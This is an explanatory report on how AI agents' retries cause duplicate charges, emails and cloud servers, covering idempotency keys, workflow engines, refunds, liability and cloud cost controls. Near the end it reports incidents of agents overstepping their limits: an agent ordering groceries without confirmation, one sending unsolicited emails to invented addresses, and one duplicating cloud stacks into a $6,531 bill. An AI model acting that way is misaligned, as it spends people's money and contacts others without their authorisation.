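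Li tested a wrapper of the same design, and a more elaborate wrapper called the guard, on agents with an ordinary prompt. The guard also attaches keys where a service accepts them, checks again after any documented lag, and blocks a repeat that it can't verify, telling the model to escalate instead. When an outcome is unknown, it adds a note to the model's tool results. The table gives the share of episodes with a fault that ended in exactly-once success.

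| | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | MAI-Code-1.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 79% | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Check before retry | 78% | 77% | 73% | 62% |
| Guard | 76% | 77% | 76% | 76% |
| Perfect knowledge of every request, including those in flight | 88% | 88% | 88% | 83% |

The simple wrapper changed little because these agents mostly checked already. The guard brought the weakest model up to the level of the others, so it is worthwhile for a business that uses a cheap model.

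The guard made things worse for GPT-6 Sol on late commits, where duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model received a note that the guard would verify before any identical retry. It then escalated to the operator in only 3% of episodes, down from 12% without the guard, and checked and then retried in 88%, up from 59%. The guard ran its checks, but they couldn't detect a request still in flight. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is uncertain without promising to settle it.

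That explanation is plausible, but Li didn't test it directly on this model. In a separate test on the two models that the guard helped most, Li removed the note and their duplicate rate stayed at 36%.

The last row of the table shows the most that any software on the agent's side could achieve. Even software with perfect knowledge of what would happen to each request reached only 87% exactly-once success overall. Nearly all the remaining duplicates came from redeliveries of writes that accepted no key. When Li let every write accept a key and used the guard to attach the keys, success rose to 99%.

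### The choice of harness made little difference

Li also ran the tests in three production harnesses, GitHub's Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and compared them with the minimal harness from the main experiment. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran in all four. These are its duplicate rates:

| Harness | Keys on a few writes | The same, with the guard | Keys on every write, no guard |
|---|---|---|---|
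| Minimal | 35% | 34% | 0% |
| Copilot CLI | 37% | 36% | 0% |
| Hermes | 35% | 31% | 0% |
| Codex CLI | 36% | 37% | 0% |

Changing the services' rules eliminated the duplicates in every harness, while the choice of harness had almost no effect on them. The harnesses differed far more in how many tokens (the units of text that models process) they used. An episode in Codex CLI used about 153,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 in the minimal harness.

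This is consistent with the damage from hidden retries, because these harnesses evidently didn't retry writes silently. If they had, lost replies would have produced many duplicates, but with GPT-5.6 Sol they produced duplicates in at most 2% of episodes. Li also gave all the harnesses the same instructions and restricted them to the simulated services' tools, which removed some of their usual differences. A harness with different retry settings could do much worse.

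### What a workflow engine records

A crash can erase the conversation, which is the model's only record of what it has done. Workflow engines such as Temporal and AWS Step Functions save the result of each completed step, so after a crash they continue from the first step without a saved result.

If the process crashes during the receipt step for invoice 1042, after the engine has saved the result of the charge, the engine doesn't repeat the charge. But if it crashes after the payment company has charged the card and before the engine has saved the result, the step is still recorded as unfinished, and the engine runs it again. Like an agent retrying after a timeout, the engine has no record that the first charge succeeded.

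The solution is to record the decision to charge as a separate step. The engine saves the model's complete tool call and its key in one step, and sends the request in the next. If the second step has to run again, the engine sends the saved request instead of getting a new one from the model. Zheng and colleagues note that existing protections against repeats rely on the caller sending an identical request, which an agent can't guarantee if its model writes the request again.

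Many agent frameworks offer a simpler kind of saved state, called a checkpoint, which doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated calls or similar problems in 12 frameworks, though the reports don't show how often these problems occur. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes an invoice workflow that saves its state only after the payment step has finished. If the workflow is interrupted during that step, it can pay the invoice again when it resumes.

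*Resume Means Resume* (2026) tested a framework whose documentation says that a restored task does not run completed work again. In one test, a step finished, the framework saved a checkpoint, and the next step failed. After restoring the task, the framework ran the completed step again. Its internal counter still ended at the correct value, 11, because the framework had rebuilt its state from the beginning. Only a separate count of outside effects showed that the step had run twice.

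A developer testing recovery should therefore count the charges at the payment company, or at a simulated one, rather than rely on the framework's state.

### Holding an effect back

Some researchers have built systems that delay an outside action until the rest of the task has succeeded. This prevents a different kind of unwanted effect, such as a confirmation email for a booking that later fails.

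*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups related calls into a transaction. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them later. It holds the email and reports to the agent that it is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

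When several agents share a resource, Atomix also waits for earlier work on it to finish. Each transaction *T* has a position *e*(*T*) in a common order. For each resource *r*, such as a booking, Atomix keeps a marker, *frontier*(*r*), which shows how far all earlier work on it has finished. The transaction can complete only if

*frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that it has read or changed.

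The researchers tested this in 500 trials per method where the workflow had to be abandoned and its email should never have been sent.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Undo completed actions afterwards | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly classified | 300 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where they should have been sent. Its protection depends on a developer labeling each tool correctly, as the last row shows. Two older methods also sent no emails by mistake, but they needed more code for each tool.

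In the invoice errand, Atomix would probably run the payment immediately if it accepts an idempotency key, and hold the receipt until the payment has succeeded, so that the customer doesn't get a receipt for a failed charge. But once Atomix releases the email, the mail service can time out, and the agent again doesn't know whether the customer received it. Atomix removes repeats only within a single running process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim full exactly-once behaviour after a crash.

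*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) deals with that situation more explicitly. It puts outside actions in an outbox, each with an idempotency key and a status. It checks the task as a whole, then releases the approved actions. After a crash, actions that were still waiting stay in the outbox. Cordon resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the first dispatch did not complete. Otherwise, it marks the action for review or compensation.

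This is close to the retry rule from RetryBench, and under it some actions will need a person to settle them. Cordon's main experiments tested leaked secrets, unsafe file changes and mass deletions. Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in that set, but none of them tested duplicates after a lost reply, so the results don't show how well the rule works.

Holding actions back also leaves the agent without their results. A queued charge has no charge ID yet, so the agent can't include the ID in the receipt or look up the charge in a later step.

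### What a tool's annotations promise

Each of these layers needs information about which calls are safe to repeat. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server can supply it in annotations. The current version, dated July 28, 2026, defines four hints about a tool's behaviour. If one of these, `idempotentHint`, is true, repeated calls with the same arguments have no additional effect. It defaults to false, so a harness should assume that an unlabelled tool is unsafe to repeat unless the tool only reads data.

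In a March blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers give "safe to retry on failure" as an example of how a client could use this hint. But they stress that annotations are hints, not enforceable contracts. The specification tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, and the post says many servers don't supply any annotations.

Even an accurate hint covers only calls with the same arguments, so it gives no guarantee if the model rewords the request. It also doesn't specify how long the server remembers a call, how to check its effect, or how late a request may still take effect. Li wants the protocol to add a standard argument for idempotency keys, a way to check every write, and documented limits on delays.

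An explicit key is more important since the July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), which removed built-in sessions. A server can now connect one call with another only through an identifier passed as an ordinary argument. It can recognise retries the same way, but each server's developer must define the argument, and the harness must be able to identify it.

*A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examined a checkout protocol that requires an idempotency key when an agent uses its ordinary web interface. The MCP version has a field for the key but doesn't require it, so a request to complete a purchase can pass every format check without one. In the paper's formal model, replaying such a request could repeat both the payment and the order. A harness that connects to a tool with an optional key should therefore add the key itself.

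## What can be repaired after a second charge or a second email?

Some duplicates will get past keys, wrappers and careful checks. A business that finds a second $49 charge for invoice 1042 can nearly always refund it, though this gets more expensive the longer it waits. It can do much less about a second receipt, because the email is already in the recipient's mailbox.

### Cancelling, refunding and disputing

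A card payment has two stages. The customer's bank first authorises the payment, which means it approves the amount and sets it aside. The business then captures the payment, which means it collects the money. Many businesses do both in one request, but they can also capture later.

Until the business captures a payment, it can cancel the payment but not refund it. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says cancelling costs nothing. The customer hasn't paid anything yet, although the hold may reduce what they can spend on the card. Once the payment has succeeded, the business can only refund it.

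Separating authorisation from capture also helps with late commits. If the agent in the earlier example had asked only for an authorisation, the late request would have created a second hold instead of a second charge. The customer would have paid twice only if the software captured both. An uncaptured hold lapses after some days. The capture request can time out too, but a retry refers to the same payment, so it normally can't collect the money twice. Stripe recommends separate capture for businesses that issue many refunds soon after payment, though its reason is cost.

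After the capture, the business has to issue a refund. The customer usually sees the credit 5 to 10 business days later. If the business acts soon after the charge, the refund may go through as a reversal, so the original charge disappears from the statement and no separate credit appears. Visa planned to extend a faster kind of refund to more countries on October 23, according to *26.Q4 Articles Under Development* (2026), a list of coming network changes from the card-technology company Marqeta.

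Refunds can also be delayed or fail. Stripe takes refunds from the business's available balance. If the balance is too low, a card refund waits until there is enough, and refunds to most other payment methods fail. A refund sent to a closed account can take up to 30 days to come back, and the business then has to find another way to pay the customer.

A refund is also a write, so an agent can time out while making one. Stripe won't refund more than the original charge, so repeating a full refund of the same charge is harmless. But the customer has two identical charges, and if the agent refunds one, gets a timeout and then refunds the other, the customer has paid nothing for invoice 1042. One task in Li's LIMBO is to refund a duplicate charge and keep the original, and the grader counts refunding the original as damage. An agent should therefore record the ID of the charge it means to refund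 before sending the request.

If the business does nothing about a duplicate charge, the customer may dispute it with the bank that issued the card. The business can accept the dispute or counter it with evidence. The bank makes the final decision, as Stripe's *An introduction to payment disputes* explains. A business whose own records show two charges for one invoice has no good reason to counter the dispute.

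If a business refunds a bank debit that the customer has also disputed, the customer may receive the money twice, once from the business and once through the bank. If a customer disputes a charge while its refund is pending, Stripe recommends dealing with the dispute instead of refunding. An agent that finds a duplicate charge should therefore check for an open dispute before it issues a refund.

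### The cost of a duplicate $49 charge

Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments* says most businesses pay nothing to issue a card refund, but Stripe doesn't return the processing fee for the original charge. At 2.9% plus 30 cents, long Stripe's standard US price for online card payments, a business that refunds a $49 charge would lose $1.72.

Stripe's *June 2025 pricing updates for disputes* lists a US fee of $15 for each dispute received and another $15 for countering it. Stripe returns the second fee if the business wins. The table assumes that Stripe keeps the processing fee after a dispute, as it does after a refund.

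| | Cancelled before capture | Refunded | Dispute accepted | Dispute countered and lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the customer | $0 | $49.00 | $49.00 | $49.00 |
| Processing fee | $0 | −$1.72 | −$1.72 | −$1.72 |
| Returned to the customer | $0 | −$49.00 | −$49.00 | −$49.00 |
| Fee for receiving the dispute | $0 | $0 | −$15.00 | −$15.00 |
| Fee for countering it | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$15.00 |
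| **Result for the business** | **$0** | **−$1.72** | **−$16.72** | **−$31.72** |

A reversal might cost less than the second column implies. Stripe says it doesn't withhold any fees for reversals, although it also says more generally on the same page that it keeps the original processing fees.

Paying an employee to find the duplicate and write to the customer will probably cost more than the $1.72. But the fees add up if software keeps retrying. In the earlier example of 18 requests without a key, the business would owe the customer 17 refunds and lose $29.24 in fees. If the customer disputed all 17 charges instead, it would lose $284.24. One duplicate is very unlikely to put a business in a card network's monitoring programme, but too many disputes will, and fines there can reach $50 to $150 per dispute, according to Stripe.

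### Who pays when an authorised agent makes a mistake?

What can be repaired after a second charge depends on whose agent made it. In the invoice example, the agent works for the business, and the customer agreed to pay $49 once. To the customer's bank, the second charge is an ordinary duplicate, which card networks have handled for decades, and the business should refund it.

Repair is harder when the agent works for the customer. Suppose someone's shopping agent orders a pair of running shoes, gets a timeout, opens a new checkout session and orders them again. The shop receives two valid orders, so it ships two pairs.

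No US statute was written for this case, but Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, considers the position between customers and their banks fairly clear:

| Payment | Main rule | If the agent goes beyond its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The law presumes the payment was authorised if the consumer gave the agent the credentials |
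| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The payment counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed |
| Commercial payment order or wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

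Another law firm, FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at twice the price. Under Regulation E, all that matters is whether the consumer authorised the transfer. Because the consumer gave the agent access, the payment may count as authorised even though they did not want that filter.

Neither firm discusses duplicates, but by the same reasoning, a customer who paid for the shoes by debit card could have trouble getting the second payment back from the bank. With a credit card, the customer could refuse the second pair and dispute the charge. Goodwin notes that the shop usually bears the loss in such disputes, though here it only filled the orders it received. Large shops can shift this risk by contract to the company behind the agent, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

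#### The banks' view

A bank can see that a payment arrived with valid credentials, but not what the customer told the agent. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for US retail banks, warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. The association still expects many customers to turn to their banks for help and compensation. It thinks new legislation may be unnecessary and suggests that the industry consider private rules covering everyone involved, including the developers of agents.

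Kelvin Chen, head of policy at the banks' association, told American Banker that people might lose all their money and not know how to get relief.

#### The customers' view

Consumer advocates worry that new technology will become an excuse for weaker protection. In a letter to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, the National Consumer Law Center (2026) argued that consumer law applies whether or not a company uses AI. It asked Congress to watch how the law is applied to agents and to reject safe harbours for the industry, which would shift the cost of misconduct to the people it hurts. Disputes are already difficult for some customers. The letter describes reports of banks that credited a disputed transfer to an account and then froze the money again within hours.

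Aaron Painter, head of the identity company Nametag, called agent purchases "the new refund trap" in an interview with Kiplinger. He recommends giving an agent its own account with a small balance. This also limits duplicate payments, because if the account starts with $60, a second $49 payment normally can't go through.

The company that runs the agent is usually better placed than the bank or the customer to prevent a duplicate caused by a retry, because its software can save the idempotency key before the first attempt and reuse it. According to Goodwin, the statutes don't settle disputes between a user and that company, so courts would have to apply general legal principles to the facts of each case, which could be slow and expensive for a small purchase.

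New laws don't seem close. Chargeflow, which sells software for handling disputes, reported in November that no US law in force resolved the question. It also quoted Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents but warned companies against using agents to avoid blame.

### What card networks and issuers changed in 2026

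Visa's formal rules went furthest. By April, its public rulebook covered agent transactions, including identity verification and a special payment token in place of the card number, according to FBT Gibbons. Goodwin says the company that provides the agent must register with Visa, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. But the newsletter TinyFish quotes a clause that makes the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If that is right, Visa's rules make mistakes less likely and easier to investigate, but leave much of the risk with the customer.

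Mastercard's public processing rules still didn't mention agents in April. The company instead announced a technical standard, Verifiable Intent, which links the consumer's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. For the running shoes, such a record might show one instruction and two purchases. A customer would need that evidence, but it doesn't determine who pays.

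American Express has promised customers the most. On April 14 it announced protection against mistaken purchases by registered agents (Fortune, 2026). The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limit the offer to US credit cards. A purchase is covered only if the agent sent American Express a purchase intent that the cardholder had authenticated, and the purchase deviated from that intent. The customer must first try to return the goods where possible. Vague instructions such as "best" may not qualify.

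A second pair of shoes seems to deviate from an instruction to buy one, so American Express's protection could well cover it. Kiplinger describes the protection as already available, but American Express describes it as a future offer and hasn't published the full terms on that page. The protection wouldn't apply to invoice 1042, because the agent there belongs to the business.

These protections apply only to card payments. FBT Gibbons points to x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay websites in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Payments settle instantly, and the customer has no right to reverse them. A customer who pays twice can only ask the recipient to send the money back.

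### How an accepted email can still go out again

Email servers had the unknown-outcome problem long before AI agents. They pass messages to each other using SMTP, the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol. The sending server transmits the text and ends it with a line containing a single full stop. The receiving server stores the message and replies with the code 250, which means it has taken responsibility for delivery.

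If the connection breaks after the receiving server has stored the message but before the sending server gets the 250 reply, both servers act as if they are responsible for delivering it. The receiver delivers its copy and the sender tries again later, so the recipient gets the message twice.

Craig Partridge described the problem of duplicate emails in RFC 1047, *Duplicate Messages and SMTP*, in February 1988. Some servers did so much work before replying that the sender gave up waiting and sent the message again. The next attempt could meet the same delay, so one message might arrive many times. Partridge advised servers to reply as soon as possible and do the remaining work afterwards, which shortens the period when a timeout can cause a duplicate but can't eliminate it. RFC 5321, a later version of the protocol from 2008, tells senders to wait at least 10 minutes for this reply and warns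 that giving up early typically produces multiple copies.

The designers of email thus accepted occasional duplicates to avoid losing messages, which is sensible for most email. But it means a receipt for invoice 1042 can be duplicated in two places, between the agent and its email service and between that service and the customer's mail server. The agent cannot influence duplication in the second place and sees a normal success, as in LIMBO's redeliveries.

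An email normally has a Message-ID, an identifier in its header. When a mail server resends a message, the ID stays the same, so the recipient's system may recognise the extra copy and hide it. When an agent calls its email service a second time, it usually creates a new message with a new ID, so the recipient's system treats it as a separate email even though the text is the same.

### Messaging services that accept keys

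Support for idempotency keys is much less consistent in messaging than in payments. The table shows what some widely used services documented in 2025. Their interfaces may have changed since, so developers should check the current version.

| Service | Protection against a repeated send |
|---|---|
| Resend (email) | An `Idempotency-Key` header, which works for 24 hours |
| Mastodon (social posts) | The same header, for up to an hour |
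| Matrix (chat) | A transaction ID that the client puts in the address of each request |
| Discord (chat) | An identifier called a nonce, which Discord checks against the past few minutes if the caller also sets `enforce_nonce` |
| Gmail API, Microsoft Graph, Amazon SES, Twilio SendGrid (email) | No idempotency key for an ordinary send |

The last row matters most for agents, because an assistant with access to someone's mailbox will often use Gmail's or Microsoft's interface. LIMBO's simulated mail service is realistic in this respect, since it doesn't accept an idempotency key either.

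Even when Resend recognises a repeated request, its servers may still have to transmit the one message twice.

### Recall, delayed sending and drafts

Outlook's recall button can remove a message from a colleague's mailbox because the same organisation controls both mailboxes. Once a message has reached another company's server, the sender can't delete it, and trying to recall it may only draw attention to it. Customer receipts nearly always go to a different organisation, so they can rarely be recalled. Many chat services let the sender delete a post, but some people will already have read it or seen a notification.

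It is better to keep the message from leaving. Gmail's "Undo Send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds so the user can cancel it. This is long enough for a person who notices a wrong name just after clicking, but probably too short for an agent that is looking for a duplicate. LIMBO's Sent folder lags by 2 minutes, so the window would close before the first copy became visible.

The harness can provide a longer delay. It could hold each receipt for ten minutes and drop any repeat with the same invoice number. It should keep the number after that too, since an agent may come back to the task hours later. Waiting ten minutes for a receipt hardly matters to customers, but the same delay would make a login code useless. As with Atomix, the final send can still time out.

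A saved draft helps with that last step. In Gmail's API, an agent can create a draft, receive its ID, and then ask Gmail to send that draft. Gmail deletes the draft when it sends the message. If the send request times out, the agent can repeat it with the same ID:

- If the first request never took effect, the draft is still there and Gmail sends it.
- If the first request did take effect, the draft has gone and the repeat gets an error.

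The draft's ID therefore works like an idempotency key on a service that doesn't offer one. Google describes this as how drafts behave, not as a guarantee for retries, so two simultaneous requests might still cause problems. Creating the draft can also time out, and if the agent retries, it may end up with two drafts. But nobody outside the business receives a draft, so the extra one is harmless unless the agent sends it. A draft also lets a person read the message before it goes out.

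All of this depends on the agent reusing the original ID. If it responds to the error by writing and sending a new draft, it will send a duplicate, much like an agent that changes its idempotency key after a saved 500 error.

### How repeats affect later email

A single duplicate receipt probably needs no follow-up unless the customer might think they have paid twice. In that case, a short explanation is worth sending.

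Sending many duplicate emails can keep a sender's later, unrelated messages out of the inbox. Mail providers decide where to deliver messages using an estimate of how trustworthy the sender is, based partly on how often recipients mark its messages as spam. In its guidelines, Google asks senders to keep their reported spam rate below 0.1% and avoid ever reaching 0.3%. If an agent sends ten copies of a receipt to each of 200 customers in one day and all 2,000 messages reach inboxes, six spam reports are enough to reach 0.3%, and the duplicates could easily provoke that many.

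Duplicate emails can draw enough complaints that mail providers delay a sender's later messages or put them in spam. The risk comes from a loop, or from a harness that silently retries every slow send on a busy day, not from one duplicate a month. Businesses that send receipts, password resets and advertising from one domain have the most to lose, because complaints about one kind of message can affect delivery of the others.

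### Documented incidents

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs available for delivery. The agent ordered a dozen through Instacart, at a total cost of $31.43, without asking him to confirm. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards had fallen short. The mistake was a single order that Fowler hadn't requested, not a duplicate caused by a retry, so an approval step would have helped but an idempotency key wouldn't have.

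A well-documented case of unwanted email comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which the nonprofit Sage gives AI agents open-ended goals and access to computers. On December 25, 2025, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 was given the goal of performing acts of kindness. In pursuit of this goal, it sent an unsolicited thank-you email to Rob Pike, one of the creators of the Go programming language, who responded angrily in public. The programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's logs. Again, there was no retry after a timeout. Sage had earlier reported that its agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, many with factual errors and most to addresses the agents had made up.

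There appears to be no well-documented public case of an AI agent charging a customer twice because of a retry. This is only slightly reassuring, because a business that notices a duplicate will usually refund it quietly, and the customer may never learn that an agent was involved. Bank records are unlikely to show the agent's involvement either. TinyFish found no dispute code for agents in the public guides of Visa or Mastercard, so a second charge made by an agent would go into the same category as one made by a faulty card terminal.

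## What do forgotten cloud resources and exhausted rate limits cost?

A customer who pays twice or gets a second receipt may well complain, but a duplicate server has no recipient to report it, so it may go unnoticed until the bill arrives.

### Two ways to lose track of a server

Suppose the business from the earlier examples has a backlog of scanned invoices. On Friday evening its agent uses Amazon EC2, AWS's server-rental service, to rent a server with GPUs, the processors that AI models need. EC2 launches the server, but the reply gets lost and the agent's request times out. The agent tries again, gets a second server, processes the invoices and deletes that server. The first server keeps running. Its ID was in the lost reply, so the agent never had a way to refer to it.

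A server can also keep running after its task ends even if no request timed out. The agent launches a server, receives its ID and starts work, but the process crashes before the agent deletes the server. If the ID existed only in the conversation, the next run starts without it. An idempotency key can't help, because there is only one server and the agent meant to create it. The harness needs a saved list of what it still has to delete.

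Deleting the server may not end the charges either. Vogel, in *You Deleted Everything and AWS Is Still Charging You*, describes getting an unexpected AWS bill after deleting a database and several servers. Disks can remain after a server is deleted, and a final snapshot can remain after a database is deleted. A reserved IP address that is no longer attached to any server costs a few dollars a month. An agent that cleans up should look for these leftovers too.

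### Client tokens in EC2

EC2's version of the idempotency key is the client token, a string of up to 64 characters. According to AWS's *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests*, a repeated launch request with the same token and parameters succeeds without launching more instances. If the parameters differ, EC2 returns an error. The response to a repeated request may include updated information, such as the server's current status, so EC2's behavior is closer to version 2 of Stripe's API than to version 1. AWS also tells developers to retry after a 500 error, which is good advice only if the retry uses the original token.

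If the caller doesn't supply a token, AWS uses a random one for that request. A second tool call gets a new token, just as it would get a new key from Stripe's libraries, so it launches a second server.

The token also has a geographical limit that an agent could easily miss. AWS divides its data centres into regions, and each region into availability zones. If the launch request names a zone, the token prevents duplicates only within that zone. An agent that requests a server in us-east-1a and repeats the request in us-east-1b with the same token gets two servers. GPU servers are often out of stock in one zone, so an agent would naturally try the next one when a launch fails. This is safe after an error that confirms there was no capacity, but not after a timeout, because the first server may have launched.

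EC2's reads can lag behind its writes. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API* warns that a query about a new server can therefore return "NotFound" even though the launch succeeded. In the forum thread *Delay AWS API response for spot requests*, a developer reported a lag of about 10 seconds for one kind of server request. An agent that takes the error to mean the launch failed will launch another server, even though it already has the first one's ID. AWS recommends repeating the query, waiting a couple of seconds at first and increasing the wait to a few minutes.

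The same "NotFound" error is more expensive after a deletion. AWS says the server could still be running, even though the error suggests it is gone. The agent should query the server's state until EC2 reports it as terminated. It can safely repeat the deletion in the meantime, because that operation is idempotent by default.

### Declaring what should exist

A launch command tells the cloud provider to add a server, so repeating it can add a second one. With tools such as Terraform and AWS CloudFormation, the developer or agent instead writes a description of the resources that should exist. The tool compares this description with what it has already created and makes only the necessary changes. If the description contains one GPU server, applying it a second time should change nothing.

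CloudFormation groups resources into a stack, whose name must be unique within an account and region. If an agent always uses the stack name `scanned-invoices`, a restarted run can find the existing resources by that name and delete them together, without a record of the server IDs.

The protection depends on the tool recognising that the description belongs to something that already exists, and this can fail in several ways:

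- The agent makes up a new stack name when it retries, such as `scanned-invoices-2`, and gets a second set of everything. It is the same mistake as adding "-retry1" to an idempotency key.
- The agent applies the description in another region or account, where the name is still free.
- Terraform records the IDs of its resources in a state file. If a restarted agent begins in an empty folder without that file, Terraform has no record of the first server and creates another.
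- The description itself is wrong. A tool that reliably maintains ten servers is of little help to someone who needed one.

These tools can also delete resources. If the agent rewrites the description from scratch and leaves out a database that the old version included, CloudFormation will normally delete the database. An agent should therefore keep the original file and check the tool's preview of the changes before applying them.

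### What one weekend costs

A duplicate server left on from 6 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday runs for 63 hours. SafeClaw's *How to Prevent AI Agents from Running Up Cloud Costs*, a vendor's page, prices AWS's p4d.24xlarge, a server with eight GPUs, at $32.77 an hour. AWS cut the price by about a third in June 2025, to roughly $22, so customers now probably pay closer to the lower price. The table shows the cost of one duplicate at both prices.

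| Time until someone or something deletes the server | At $32.77 an hour | At $22 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $5.46 | $3.67 |
| 4 hours | $131.08 | $88.00 |
| 24 hours | $786.48 | $528.00 |
| The weekend, 63 hours | $2,064.51 | $1,386.00 |
| 30 days | $23,594.40 | $15,840.00 |

A small server at one cent an hour would cost 63 cents over the same weekend and $7.20 over 30 days. Most forgotten servers are probably closer to this end of the range. The cost depends on the hourly price and how long the mistake lasts, and a business can limit both in advance.

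### Expiry times, ownership tags and quotas

An expiry time limits how long a lost server keeps running. When creating a server on EC2, the agent could include a start-up script that shuts it down after four hours and turn on the setting that deletes a server when it shuts down. The lost server is then deleted even though the agent never learned its ID. If the work takes longer, the agent has to extend the time, or the job loses whatever it hasn't saved.

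Tags, which are labels attached to a resource, help people and clean-up software decide what they can delete. Useful tags include the agent's name, the task, the person responsible and the expiry time. The agent should include them in the launch request. If it adds them in a second call, a timeout on the first leaves an untagged server, which is hard to identify later and which people may hesitate to delete in case it belongs to another department.

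A quota limits how many servers can exist at once. If the account has room for only one GPU server, the second launch fails, and the error is a hint that the first request may have worked. But AWS warns that deleted servers count towards the limit for a while, so an agent that has deleted one server may have to wait before launching the next.

A business can also forbid expensive resource types. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) recommends giving each agent workload its own AWS account, with a policy that denies large servers. It also suggests an alert when a server launches. AWS's log of API calls records a launch within minutes, while the cost can take a day to appear in the billing data. This is the difference between the first and third rows of the table above.

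### Do billing alerts arrive in time, and do they stop the spending?

An AWS budget alert usually won't catch a forgotten server right away or shut it down. AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, with 8 to 12 hours between updates, and the underlying billing data can also be late. An alert about a server left running on Friday evening may therefore arrive on Saturday. By default the alert is only a notification, so the server keeps running until somebody reads it and acts.

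AWS lets customers attach an automatic action to a budget, such as a policy that prevents the account from creating more resources. This would stop an agent caught in a loop from launching more servers, but it leaves the existing ones running. AWS (2025) also offers a free tool that can act on existing resources. When spending reaches 90% of the budget, the tool carries out the action named in each resource's tag, which can be Inform, Stop or Terminate.

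Both AWS and Google introduced stricter limits in 2026:

| Control | Stops a server that is already running? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AWS budget alert | No | Arrives hours late |
| AWS budget with a ban on new resources | No | The duplicate already exists |
| AWS tool that reads tags | Yes, if the tag says Stop or Terminate | Someone has to install it and tag the resources |
| AWS spend limit, September 2026 | Yes | Pauses everything else in the project too |
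| Google Cloud spend cap, July 2026 | No | Covers only four API-based services |

The AWS spend limit comes closest to solving the problem in the weekend example. A customer sets a monthly maximum of at least $20 for a project, and AWS pauses the project when its spending reaches that amount. AWS is rolling the feature out gradually and only to new customers, according to Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* (2026). A $5,000 limit would also not prevent a $2,000 mistake in a month when other spending is low.

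AWS offers an optional control that pauses idle resources a few days before the project would reach its limit. The check for a GPU server covers its activity over the previous 14 days, so a forgotten server could run for that long before it counts as idle. At $22 an hour, 14 days cost $7,392. If the owner takes no action for 90 days after the pause, AWS permanently deletes the project's data.

Google's spend cap wouldn't stop the server's charges. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, the cap can pause services such as the Gemini API, but persistent resources keep running and adding charges. Enforcement also isn't instant, and the customer pays for any overrun.

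Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that budget caps should be on unless the customer removes them, because agents make it easy to start things that cost money. Willison acknowledges that businesses don't want their website to go down because of a budget cap, but expects most would prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000. That seems right for experiments and personal projects. I am less sure about a shop on its busiest day of the year, but giving the agent and the shop separate accounts avoids having to choose.

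Billing data can also be wrong. In July 2026 a pricing bug made AWS show some customers estimated bills of millions or billions of dollars. Engadget's *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* reported that one user panicked and destroyed everything in the account before learning that the charges weren't real. An agent with permission to delete resources whenever an estimate looks alarming could do the same thing faster. It would be safer to let the agent stop servers, which preserves their disks, and leave deletion to a person.

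### A $6,531 bill for scanning a hobby network

The best-documented runaway cloud bill caused by an agent comes from DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise running internet infrastructure. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked to join on May 9 to index the network. Its operator had given it an AWS key and a deadline of the following week.

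The agent planned for far more capacity than it needed. It chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other services, according to InfoQ. It then applied its CloudFormation template repeatedly and duplicated the whole stack. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

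At a list price of a little over $2 an hour, five such servers would cost about $260 a day, so the duplicates, network traffic and other services must account for most of the bill. Reapplying a template under the same name in the same region would have updated the existing stack, which suggests that the agent changed the name or the region. This is the closest documented case to a duplicate caused by a retry, although there is no sign that a timeout started it.

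The size of the bill is known only from the operator's account. The conditions were also unusual, because DN42 members were playing with the agent while it ran and tried to trap it with software designed to waste a language model's time. But the agent had unrestricted permission to create resources, and the operator found out from a card charge, both of which could happen in an ordinary business.

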